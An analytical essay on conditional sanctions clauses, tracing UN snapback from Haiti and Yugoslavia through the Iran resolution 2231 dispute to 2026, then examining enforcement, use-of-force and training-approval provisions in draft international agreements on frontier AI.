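| Haiti, resolution 861 | UN Secretary-General | Sanctions return only after a new Council decision | None | Council restored the sanctions in October 1993 | Governments that want the sanctions back |
| Yugoslavia, resolution 1022 | High Representative or military commander; Secretary-General for a failure to sign | Sanctions return automatically unless the Council decides otherwise | Five days | Nobody used the clause; Council terminated the sanctions in October 1996 | Governments that want the sanctions to stay suspended |
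| Iraq, resolution 1284 | Head of either inspectorate | Sanctions return unless the Council decides otherwise, or when a suspension expires | Five days after a report; 120 days without renewal | The suspension never began | Governments that want the sanctions suspended |
| Beef hormones, WTO | A WTO panel, subject to appeal | Permission to retaliate ends once the panel confirms compliance | None | Permission survived the EC's claim of compliance; the parties settled | In practice, the state that claims to have complied |
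| Greece, Kyoto Protocol | Enforcement branch, advised by expert reviewers | Branch must suspend trading after an adverse finding, and restores it after a favourable one | No fixed end | Suspended in April 2008, restored in November | The state that wants to trade again |
| Syria, OPCW | Director-General; from November 2025, the Executive Council | Rights return once all measures are complete; later, once the Executive Council accepts the progress made | None | Restored in July 2026 under the later rule | The state that wants its rights back |

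The Security Council was explicit about how sanctions on Haiti and Yugoslavia could return. It suspended similar sanctions two years apart and relied on similar reports, but it required a vote to reimpose those on Haiti and a vote to prevent those on Yugoslavia from returning. Delegates could see from the text which side would need a majority and which could rely on a veto. The Kyoto and OPCW rules were also fairly clear that the suspended state had to satisfy somebody before it regained its rights. The WTO case was the only one in which a tribunal had to supply the missing rule, and it did so nine years after the retaliation began.

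These cases did not test the automatic clauses. A vote reinstated the sanctions on Haiti, and the competent bodies decided to restore the rights of Greece and Syria. Nobody triggered the Yugoslav clause, and the Iraqi one never took effect.

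## Iran, 2015 to 2026: sanctions that return unless the Security Council votes otherwise

Governments have twice invoked the clause that restores UN sanctions on Iran unless the Security Council votes otherwise. The United States did so alone in 2020, and nearly every other Council member treated the attempt as void. France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked it in 2025. Most Council members and the UN Secretariat consider that the sanctions then returned, but Russia and China deny it.

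The snapback clause comes from the nuclear deal of July 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Affaki (2020), in *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back*, recalls that few observers at the time paid attention to paragraphs 36 and 37, which cover dispute settlement and contain the snapback procedure.

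### From a complaint to the return of sanctions

The JCPOA was a political arrangement rather than a treaty, so its participants needed the Security Council to make the rules on UN sanctions binding. The Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2231 (2015)* on 20 July 2015 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). The resolution endorsed the deal and set out the conditions under which sanctions would end and could return.

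Relief also began automatically. Under paragraph 7, the earlier sanctions resolutions would end once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. The UN Security Council (2016) received that report on 16 January 2016, and the relief took effect the same day without another vote.

The route back to sanctions runs through both texts:

1. A participant takes its complaint to the Joint Commission, on which all the participants sit. The commission has fifteen days to resolve it.
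2. Any participant may then refer the matter to the foreign ministers for another fifteen days. Either side of the dispute can also ask a three-member advisory board for a non-binding opinion, at the same time or instead.
3. The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion for up to five days.
4. If the complaining participant is still dissatisfied and believes the problem amounts to "significant non-performance", it may stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.
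5. The notice starts a thirty-day clock, within which the Council must vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted a draft after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
6. If the Council adopts no such resolution, six old sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day, "unless the Security Council decides otherwise".

Without extensions, the whole process takes up to 65 days. The government that gave notice can stop it within the 30 days by informing the Council that the parties have resolved the issue, so it has a month to bargain.

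A participant can trigger snapback if it believes that significant non-performance has occurred. No independent body has to find a breach, and neither the IAEA nor the advisory board has to agree. Snapback also requires no new decision to impose sanctions. By contrast, the Yugoslav clause of 1995, a forerunner of this one, required one of two named officials to report a failure.

The clause also brings back "all of the provisions" of the six resolutions, whether Iran has slightly exceeded a limit or expelled every inspector. This probably made the clause hard to use against small violations, because the complaining government would have used its whole threat at once.

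The returned sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed before the date of return, provided the contracts are consistent with the deal, resolution 2231 and the previous resolutions. Read literally, the last condition leaves unprotected a contract to sell Iran something the old resolutions banned. The Council also decided not to penalise companies retroactively for business that had complied with all these texts before the sanctions returned.

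Iran could complain about another participant and then stop performing its own commitments, but a notice to the Council could restore sanctions only on Iran. When the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran could therefore reduce its compliance but could not make the Council penalise the United States.

### The reversed veto

As with Yugoslavia, the Council needed nine votes and no veto to keep the sanctions lifted; otherwise they would return. Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran with a veto, while the United States, Britain or France could each guarantee the return of the sanctions by voting against continued relief, even if the other fourteen members voted for it.

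This arrangement probably made the deal possible, because Western governments could agree to lift UN sanctions without relying on Russia and China to help restore them if Iran cheated. Russia and China gave up their power to block the sanctions' return but, like every participant, kept the right to start the process of restoring them.

The same resolution set a default in Iran's favour for some purchases of nuclear equipment. The Joint Commission reviewed each proposed sale, and any sale it recommended counted as approved unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. Any permanent member could therefore protect a recommended sale by vetoing that resolution. By choosing which outcome needed a vote, the drafters made these sales hard to block and sanctions relief easy to end.

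Paragraph 7 of Resolution 2231 provides that the old sanctions "shall be terminated", yet under paragraph 12 the same provisions "shall apply in the same manner as they applied before". Reimposing terminated sanctions requires a new Council decision, so the two paragraphs are compatible if the Council made that decision in advance, in July 2015, and attached a condition to it. In substance, the Council had suspended the sanctions. A drafter who wants this result would do better to write "suspend", because "terminate" lets a party argue that there are no sanctions left to restore.

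Under paragraph 8, all of resolution 2231 would terminate on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's Adoption Day. From then on, nobody could restore the old sanctions through snapback, and the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue. Under paragraph 9, the resolution would not terminate if the old sanctions had already returned.

### 2020: notice from a state that had left

In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions. In 2020 his administration sought to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was due to expire that October. On 14 August the Council rejected the American draft, which only the United States and the Dominican Republic supported. Six days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran.

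Resolution 2231 gives the right to give notice to a "JCPOA participant State". The United States argued that paragraph 10 defines the "JCPOA participants" by naming them, that the list includes the United States, and that no provision removes a state that leaves. On this reading, the United States had given up its commitments under the deal but kept its separate right under the resolution.

The American argument has some textual support, since the Council could have amended the list after 2018 and did not. But "participant" ordinarily means someone who takes part, and the American order of May 2018 was headed "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA". Paragraph 10 is also meant to encourage the listed governments to settle their disputes through the deal's procedures, which the United States had abandoned. Critics of the American notice could also cite the ICJ's 1971 opinion on Namibia, in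 which the court reasoned that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights it derives from the same relationship. The case against the notice was therefore considerably stronger, though the resolution would have been clearer if it had let only states still taking part give notice.

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected to the notice. Indonesia's ambassador, who was president that month, said he was not in a position to take further action, and nobody put a resolution to continue sanctions relief to a vote. If the notice was valid, these objections did not help Iran, because the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted such a resolution. The United States therefore declared them back in force on 19 September. Secretary-General António Guterres declined to act while the sanctions' status was uncertain, and the UN did not restore the sanctions committee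 or its list of sanctioned people and companies.

The remaining participants carried on with the deal. That December their ministers described resolution 2231 as "fully in force" and welcomed the prospect of an American "return", in a statement quoted in a facilitator's report to the UN Security Council. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the claim that the sanctions had come back.

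Resolution 2231 specified the consequences of a valid notice, but not who would decide whether a notice was valid. In practice, the Council's president and the Secretariat had to decide whether to act on a notice, and in 2020 they followed the view of the large majority of Council members.

### 2025: notice from three European governments

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had never left the deal. On 14 January 2020 they took a complaint about Iran to the Joint Commission. But according to Iran Watch, the participants extended their discussion on 23 January, then extended it indefinitely on 4 February. Iran later exceeded the deal's limits by a wide margin. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iran restricted inspections further. The three governments notified the Council on 28 August.

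They kept negotiating during the thirty days. By 19 September their foreign ministers had met Iran's foreign minister twice, according to Daily Sabah's *UN Security Council keeps Iran sanctions, leaves room for delay*. They had also offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

Iran, Russia and China made three main objections to the notice.

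They argued first that the Europeans had broken the deal and so lost the right to enforce it. The accusation had some basis, because in October 2023 the three governments kept sanctions that the deal scheduled them to lift, citing Iran's violations as justification. But unlike the United States in 2018, they had not renounced the deal. If an accusation of misconduct were enough to disqualify a complaining state, Iran could have blocked the clause at any time, since no court or council had the power to rule on the accusation.

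Iran also maintained that its reductions in compliance were a lawful response to the American withdrawal. Paragraph 36 allows an aggrieved participant to stop performing its commitments, but it does not prevent the others from notifying the Council when that happens. Iran could therefore have acted within its rights under the deal and still faced the return of sanctions. That was harsh on Iran, which had lost much of the promised economic benefit because of the American withdrawal.

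Finally, the Europeans had not completed the steps in paragraph 36, because their 2020 complaint had remained under discussion without a deadline. This objection has some weight, because under paragraph 37 a notice should describe the complaining state's good-faith efforts to exhaust the process. But resolution 2231, the binding text, only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures. Britain's ambassador told the Council that the mechanism required only a participant's notification, and she was probably right, given the wording of the resolution's paragraph 11.

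South Korea, as the Council's president, put forward the draft to keep the sanctions lifted (Amiri 2025, *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions*). The Council voted on 19 September, and the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against, and two abstentions (Guyana and South Korea). The draft fell five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto.

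On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, until 18 April 2026. They cited an inspection agreement that Iran and the IAEA had signed in Cairo on 9 September. France replied that Iran still had not shown where some 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were, and Slovenia's delegate wanted any extension to have precise conditions. The draft failed by the same count, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records. Russia's representative said "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void".

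The thirty days ended at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*, 2025). The returning measures included an arms embargo, restrictions on ballistic missiles, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on transfers of nuclear technology, according to *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (Massoud, 2025). None of these measures authorised the use of force.

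### Who treats the sanctions as in force

The UN Secretariat holds that the old sanctions applied again from 27 September 2025. The United Nations reported in June 2026 that the Secretariat had restored the committee's website and the sanctions list, which it did not do in 2020. The European Union restored its own related sanctions within two days of the deadline.

In June 2026 France read a statement calling on every UN member to implement the sanctions. It also spoke for Britain, the United States, Bahrain, Denmark, Greece, Latvia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). Participants in the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of states that cooperate against illicit weapons shipments, renewed their commitment to the sanctions on the first anniversary, as Daily Baltic's *Lithuania joins statement backing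 UN sanctions on Iran* (2026) reports. The G7 governments renewed theirs in November, according to Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026).

Russia, China and Iran maintain that the Europeans never validly triggered snapback and that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, from the Iranian state agency Mehr News, reports both arguments from the Russian ambassador. The dispute still depends on whether the Europeans' notice of August 2025 was valid. If it was, paragraph 9 of the resolution cancelled the expiry. If it was not, the resolution did expire, and the Europeans can no longer repeat the procedure correctly.

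Russia has also argued that the United States cannot trigger snapback because it left the deal. That was a good objection in 2020, but it does not apply to a notice from three other governments.

Two Council members, Pakistan and Somalia, have taken less definite positions. Pakistan voted for continued relief in September 2025, Somalia voted against it, and both have since abstained on the sanctions machinery. At the March 2026 meeting, Pakistan's delegate described the Council as divided and Somalia's called for a balanced approach, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

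### A committee that never met

The Security Council set up a committee in 2006, under resolution 1737, to oversee the Iran sanctions. The committee formally returned in September 2025, but Russia and China prevented it from working. Sanctions committees decide by consensus, so either government could do this alone. By September 2026 the committee had not met since its return, and Russia and China had blocked its quarterly report for the fourth time, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

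The committee also had no appointed chair. In March, Pakistan's delegate said the quarrel was holding up the choice of chairs for the Council's other subsidiary bodies too, and he suggested handling the Iran committee separately. In June, the American delegate described the Council's president as the committee's acting chair, according to a UN transcript.

The Council could still hold public debates about the sanctions, because a vote on the agenda is procedural and no member can veto it. In March eleven members voted to hold the meeting, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. A government could vote to discuss the dispute without believing that the sanctions existed, so the vote on the expert panel six months later is better evidence of what members believed.

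The panel's job was to investigate sanctions violations. The Council had created it in resolution 1929 for an initial year, so its mandate returned with the sanctions and was due to run out on 27 September 2026. Guterres proposed experts, but the members never approved them. On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, which presupposes that the sanctions applied, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Russia and China vetoed the extension (AP, *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*, in Siasat), so the panel expired without starting work.

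Britain said the vetoes would make it harder for the Council to supervise the sanctions, but insisted that the sanctions "remain fully in force" and bind every UN member (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*). On 1 October the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, announced that Washington would form its own panel and invite others to join. He did not explain how it would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. One model is the team that a group of governments formed to monitor the sanctions on North Korea after Russia vetoed the UN panel for those sanctions in March 2024.

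Waltz also accused Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. If this is true, a permanent member ignored the arms embargo within months of its return. The experts who would normally have investigated the accusation never took office.

### Iran and the inspectors

Iran warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. By September 2025 it had already stopped performing most of them, so the threat was much weaker. Iran could still refuse to carry out the Cairo agreement on inspections, and it formally ended that agreement in November 2025, after the IAEA's board adopted a resolution criticising it.

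A year later the IAEA still could not verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The agency's last estimate was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

In November Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume while the United States threatened further attacks. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, relaying an AP report on a confidential IAEA document, adds that inspectors had not visited the three bombed sites since June 2025. The agency also did not know exactly where a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan was. Its staff visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in September 2026, but that plant uses low-enriched Russian fuel and is not the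 main concern.

This loss of access began with the bombing of June 2025, and snapback did not cause most of it. Renewed war in 2026 gave Iran another reason, or pretext, to keep inspectors out. The return of sanctions may have made matters worse by giving Iran a reason to abandon the Cairo agreement, and it did not secure the cooperation that the Europeans had demanded in exchange for delaying snapback.

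### Did the reversed veto work?

Snapback mattered because it prevented Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions. Under the ordinary voting rule, the American attempt to extend the arms embargo failed in August 2020, and so did the extension of the expert panel in September 2026, although eleven members supported it. Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed a European proposal for new sanctions in 2025.

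Majority support also mattered. In 2020 the Council's president and the Secretariat took no action on a notice that thirteen members rejected. In 2025 nine members voted against continued relief, and the Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force. The reversed veto let a majority prevail over Russia and China, but no single government has yet used it successfully against nearly all the other members. The two notices also came from states with very different legal standing, so it is hard to know what officials would have done with a clearly valid notice that most members opposed.

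Critics can reasonably argue that the restored sanctions are weak because Russia and China, two permanent members of the Security Council, refuse to recognise them. Both had voted for the six original resolutions, and Iran could not easily replace them as suppliers or customers. When the resolutions returned in 2025, they no longer had the two countries' support, so a company in China now has little reason to fear its own government if it breaks the sanctions.

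Still, the disputed notice only partly explains the weak enforcement. Russia ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024, although nobody claimed those sanctions had lapsed. It might well have obstructed the Iran committee even if it had accepted that the sanctions on Iran had returned. Resolution 2231 also contributed to the problem. It protected the sanctions against a veto but left the committee dependent on consensus and the panel dependent on annual renewal. It could have provided for a chair to take office automatically and for the experts' mandate to last as long as the sanctions.

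The return of sanctions still had some value. It gave governments that wanted to act, including some in the Gulf, a basis in UN law for seizing cargo and freezing assets. It also meant that anyone who wants to lift the sanctions must find nine votes and avoid a veto. These effects are a fair defence of snapback for sanctions, but not for permission to use force.

### The effect of a fixed expiry date

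The Europeans acted when they did largely because their right to restore the sanctions ended on 18 October 2025. They had accused Iran of serious violations for more than five years without notifying the Council. The process took thirty days from notification, so they had to give notice by about 17 September. Giving notice in late August also let them finish while South Korea held the Council's presidency, before Russia was due to take over on 1 October.

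The bombing in June and the loss of inspections gave France, Germany and the United Kingdom another reason to act, but their offer to extend resolution 2231 suggests that its expiry date was decisive. They were prepared to postpone the sanctions if they could keep the option of imposing them later. When Iran refused the offer, they had to use that option within weeks or lose it permanently. Even a vote on 19 September to continue sanctions relief would have left them no time to try again, because the notice period would have run past the expiry date.

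The expiry date also reversed the advantage that snapback gave the Europeans. They could bring back the sanctions without a vote before 18 October, but moving that date required nine votes and no veto. Russia and China could therefore block any extension whose terms they disliked, and Iran could hope to gain by delay. The Russian and Chinese draft would have moved the date by six months without requiring Iran to do anything first. A state under suspicion has less reason to make concessions when the other side's main threat is about to expire, although Iran misjudged whether the Europeans would carry it out.

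The Council could have made the ending less abrupt by letting a notice, or an unresolved complaint to the Joint Commission, pause the ten-year period until the dispute was over. It could also have tied the end of the sanctions threat to the IAEA's "Broader Conclusion", a formal finding that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use. The deal already used that finding to bring forward an earlier stage of sanctions relief, but the final date did not depend on it. Iran would have resisted such a condition, since questions that inspectors could not resolve might have prolonged the threat indefinitely. A fixed date gave Iran certainty about when its special treatment would end, but it also meant that the right to restore sanctions would end on the same day, whatever the inspectors had found.

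## Draft agreements on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Researchers and campaigners have written model agreements on frontier AI that are far more detailed than anything governments have discussed. Two of them permit members to use force against a state that tries to build superintelligence. Both let each member judge for itself whether the permission applies, which avoids the dispute that divided the Security Council over Iraq. Most proposals explain who may stop a training run in much more detail than who may restart it.

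*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's November 2025 draft, with notes on each of its fifteen articles. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a similar text whose drafters write that they are "not well-versed in international law". Both groups expect negotiators to revise their work. The drafts are still worth reading closely because the disputes over Iraq and Iran depended on a few words.

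### Who finds a breach

Article XI, on disputes, is almost the same in both texts. A party that suspects another of a violation notifies that party, the Executive Council and the Director-General, who runs the agreement's technical body. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If the complaining party is not satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the Council to adjudicate and to order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call.

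If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what both drafts call Protective Actions, which can include military force. The Council has no deadline for its finding.

The drafts differ mainly in who sits on the Council. In the MIRI draft it initially consists of the United States and China, and Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions. Challenge inspections explicitly need consensus. The draft does not define "proactive", but the term presumably covers a finding that leads to sanctions. No rule makes an accused member step aside, so if the United States accused China of a secret training run, China could block the inspection, the finding and any recommendation to act. The United States and China could, however, find a smaller member such as Brazil in breach without giving it or anyone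 else a vote.

The Council in the book's draft is made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two-year terms. It decides by majority and no member has a veto, so it could find against the United States or China. A challenge inspection needs a majority of the whole Council, or eight votes, but a finding of breach requires only "a majority", with a quorum of two-thirds. The draft leaves unclear whether this is a majority of the whole Council or of those voting. If it is a majority of those voting, six members at a meeting of ten could find a violation and recommend military action.

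Majority voting allows a finding against a great power, but a great power that can be outvoted may never join. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China, and that powerful states will join only if it serves their security and economic interests. Their consensus rule makes membership more attractive to the two governments, but it also makes the disputes procedure likely to fail whenever they accuse each other. The draft offsets this slightly by requiring the technical body to pass all its information to both, so each would know a good deal about the other's conduct even though it could not obtain a formal finding.

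### A standing permission to act

Article XII lets a party act without any finding. In both drafts, a party may take Protective Actions when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting, or "imminently intends" to conduct, prohibited activities aimed at superintelligence. The actions include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military means. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first, except in emergencies or when time is short.

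Article II makes "credible evidence" of a government's aims easier to establish by providing that unauthorised AI development in violation of the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. A member that can show a secret run of slightly more than 10^24 FLOP therefore does not have to prove what the developer hoped to build. This helps enforcement because intentions are hard to prove. It also treats a state that miscounted its training compute the same as one racing to build superintelligence, leaving only the requirements of necessity and proportionality to protect it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models that had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so exceeding that threshold is weak evidence of imminent catastrophe.

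The acting state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Article XII does not require it to publish the evidence. The action must end when any one of three things happens:

- The coalition (in the book's draft, the treaty's agency) certifies that the prohibited activities have ceased.
- The target verifiably surrenders its chips or other relevant assets, or they are destroyed.
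- The acting party itself decides that the threat has abated.

In each case, the permission in Article XII outlasts the action. Both agreements have unlimited duration, and neither suspends the permission after an action or limits how often a member may use it. If the suspected project restarts a month after a strike, any party with credible evidence may act again without first reviving the permission or obtaining a finding from any body.

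A second Protective Action does not require a fresh decision, but it probably requires fresh evidence. The acting state publicly commits to stop once its stated conditions are met, and it would break that commitment if it resumed bombing on the old evidence. Article XII does not list the disputes procedure among the steps that should come before a Protective Action. Article I does commit the parties to that procedure in order to minimise unnecessary Protective Actions, and "last resort" could mean that they have to complete it before using force. But Scher and colleagues only express the hope that the procedure will be fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling, and add that no agreement can stop a party from taking action it considers necessary for its security.

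In 2003 the United States claimed that each state could judge for itself whether Iraq's breaches had revived the 1990 authorisation to use force. Article XII gives every member that power against every possible target, which at least removes the ambiguity about who decides. Scher and colleagues explain that they made the permission explicit because deterrence is central to the agreement, and a government planning to cheat could not rely on a deadlocked council to protect it. The danger of this arrangement grows with membership, because if a hundred states may act on their own assessment of the evidence, the one that attacks will probably be the most alarmed or have another reason for wanting to attack.

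The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can respond to an unjustified one with the measures in Article XI. Under the MIRI draft, the consensus rule would presumably let the United States or China veto any criticism of its own strike. Either could probably also prolong its own action by vetoing the certificate, because the technical body would be the obvious issuer and each Council member may veto that body's decisions. The attack would then continue until the target lost or surrendered the relevant assets, or the attacker decided to stop. Under the book's draft, a majority of the Council could condemn the action, and the Council must report on it to a conference of all the parties.

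Parties also promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocation or retaliate against them. This promise covers only actions that meet the requirements of Article XII, and the Council does not consider whether an action met them until later. A government whose data centre had just been bombed would have to decide within hours whether the attack was measured, and the clause seems very unlikely to restrain a government whose citizens had been killed.

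### States that leave or never join

Under Article XV, a state that wants to leave must cite extraordinary events, as under the NPT, and give twelve months' notice. During those months it must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. MIRI explains that departing states would be especially dangerous because the coalition is expected to include the countries with most of the world's AI hardware.

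A state cannot escape the enforcement authorisation by leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the sanctions imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it withdrew from the NPT. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, so they do not show that individual treaty members may act against a former member.

Neither draft provides that a suspended notice of withdrawal lapses, so both leave open the gap that North Korea used. The duty to dismantle makes the gap less useful, because a state that complied and then suspended its notice near the end of the twelve months would already have given up its clusters. If it had not complied, the other states would at least have had months of warning.

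States that never joined are exposed in the same way. MIRI argues that the agreement can work without universal membership because a coalition that controls the chip supply can deny outsiders the hardware for frontier training. It describes escalating responses to any actor that moves towards superintelligence, from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. Article XII lets a member skip the earlier steps in an emergency.

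### Can a treaty authorise force?

Article XII of the MIRI draft has to be reconciled with the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which under Article 103 prevails over any other treaty. Article 53 of the Charter adds to the difficulty by allowing regional organisations to take enforcement action only with the Security Council's authorisation. The draft's coalition would not be regional, but it would be odd if it had more freedom to use force than organisations the Charter expressly provides for.

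The objection could threaten the whole agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. When the International Law Commission drafted this provision in the 1960s, one of its examples was a treaty contemplating unlawful force. Article 44 of the Convention does not allow the offending clause to be removed to save the rest, so a government that wanted to escape the training ban could argue that Article XII had made the whole treaty void. A court would probably avoid this result by reading Article XII as permitting only force that the Charter already allows. Negotiators could add a sentence saying so, but Article XII would then create no new right to use force.

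A dispute over Cyprus shows how such a clause can work. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, it signed a Treaty of Guarantee with Britain, Greece and Turkey, promising to maintain its independence and constitution and not to unite with another state. If anyone broke the treaty, Article IV required the three guarantors to consult one another. If they could not act together, each reserved "the right to take action" with the sole aim of restoring the state of affairs the treaty had created. Article IV did not mention force or empower any body to decide whether the treaty had been broken.

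On 15 July 1974 Greek officers commanding the Cypriot National Guard, backed by the military government in Athens, overthrew President Makarios and installed a supporter of union with Greece. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London to propose joint action, but Britain declined. Turkey landed troops on 20 July, relying on Article IV. It had a good case that the treaty had been broken, and it had consulted at least one of the other guarantors.

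Within days, the new government in Nicosia and the military government in Athens both collapsed. Turkey kept its troops on the island. When peace talks in Geneva failed, it launched a second offensive on 14 August and took more than a third of Cyprus. Article IV allowed action only to restore the constitutional order of 1960, but nobody restored it, and Turkish troops are still there.

The Security Council never ruled on whether Article IV permitted force. In resolution 353, on the day of the landing, it demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention, but it exempted troops present under international agreements from its request to withdraw. In August, in resolution 360, it recorded its "formal disapproval" of the unilateral military actions against Cyprus. Cyprus had argued since the crisis of 1963 and 1964 that "action" could mean only peaceful action, because force would violate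 the Charter. Defenders of Turkey's position answer that the guarantors could already make diplomatic protests, so a right to do only that would have added nothing. That is a reasonable argument about what the words meant in 1960, but it does not explain how four governments could create an exception to the Charter.

Article XII has more safeguards than the Treaty of Guarantee, as it expressly prohibits regime change and permanent occupation and requires the acting state to publish its conditions for stopping. A strike on a data centre may also be over in an hour, whereas an occupation can last indefinitely. But the Treaty of Guarantee also restricted the purpose of any action, and that restriction did not make Turkey withdraw once the coup had failed. No outside body could declare that the permission had ended. The United States or China could be in much the same position under the MIRI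 draft.

The drafters' main answer to the legal objection is self-defence. Article XII cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, declares that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party, and adds that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to begin. The classic test, from an American complaint about Britain's destruction of the steamer *Caroline* in 1837, requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run will seldom meet that standard. Scher and colleagues themselves write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a clear violation of the Charter. The drafters cite more recent strikes on Iraq and Iran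 as precedents, but these show only that governments carry out such attacks, not that the attacks are lawful.

The self-defence argument would be much stronger if almost every state joined. Later agreement and practice can affect how a treaty is interpreted, so a declaration by nearly all UN members that a large secret training run threatens their survival might change the accepted meaning of Article 51. The same declaration by the United States, China and a few partners could not change it for a state outside the agreement. A government with convincing evidence of an imminent catastrophe would probably not wait for legal advice, but that does not establish a legal right to act.

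The other possible answer is consent. Neither draft uses the word, but a party that joins accepts Article XII and promises not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. A government can lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, but it is much less clear that a treaty can count as the invitation when the current government is telling the troops to stay out. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 comes close to such advance consent, since it gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. But intervention requires a decision by the Union's Assembly of heads of state and government, whereas Article XII lets a single state decide, even a hostile neighbour.

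The MIRI draft's amendment rules make consent an even less convincing justification for force. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect by consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could widen the permission to use force against other members without asking them. In the book's draft, every party must accept an amendment, but one recommended by the Council takes effect unless a party rejects it within ninety days. A small state could at least block a change to the terms on which it had consented to be attacked. Under either draft, consent is a poor justification for attacking a state that has left the agreement.

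MIRI's summary describes Article XII in two ways. In one place it says the agreement "acknowledges the right" of states to take military action, and in another that Article XII "authorizes" them to act. If the article only acknowledges an existing right, it is compatible with the UN Charter and still useful, because it limits targets, occupation and duration, but a member could not rely on it where general international law gave no right to use force. If the article creates a new right, it probably has no legal effect against a state that objects.

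### Stopping and restarting a training run

The operating permissions in these drafts raise fewer legal problems, and their rules for suspension are more explicit. The drafts allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP with approval. Under the MIRI draft, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve the run in writing at the facility before it starts. Either may refuse or demand changes, and neither has a deadline. Under the book's draft, a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice, but the applicant's government can appeal against excessive delay.

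Thirty days is a long time for a project of this size. With the same assumptions as before, a thousand H100 chips would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. The wait would roughly double the length of the project. The rule on silence still seems the better one for runs below the limit, since an agency that is worried needs only to send a notice, while one that has no objection cannot hold up the work by doing nothing. The MIRI rule would let either rival stop permitted research in the other's territory, or in any other member's, without giving a reason.

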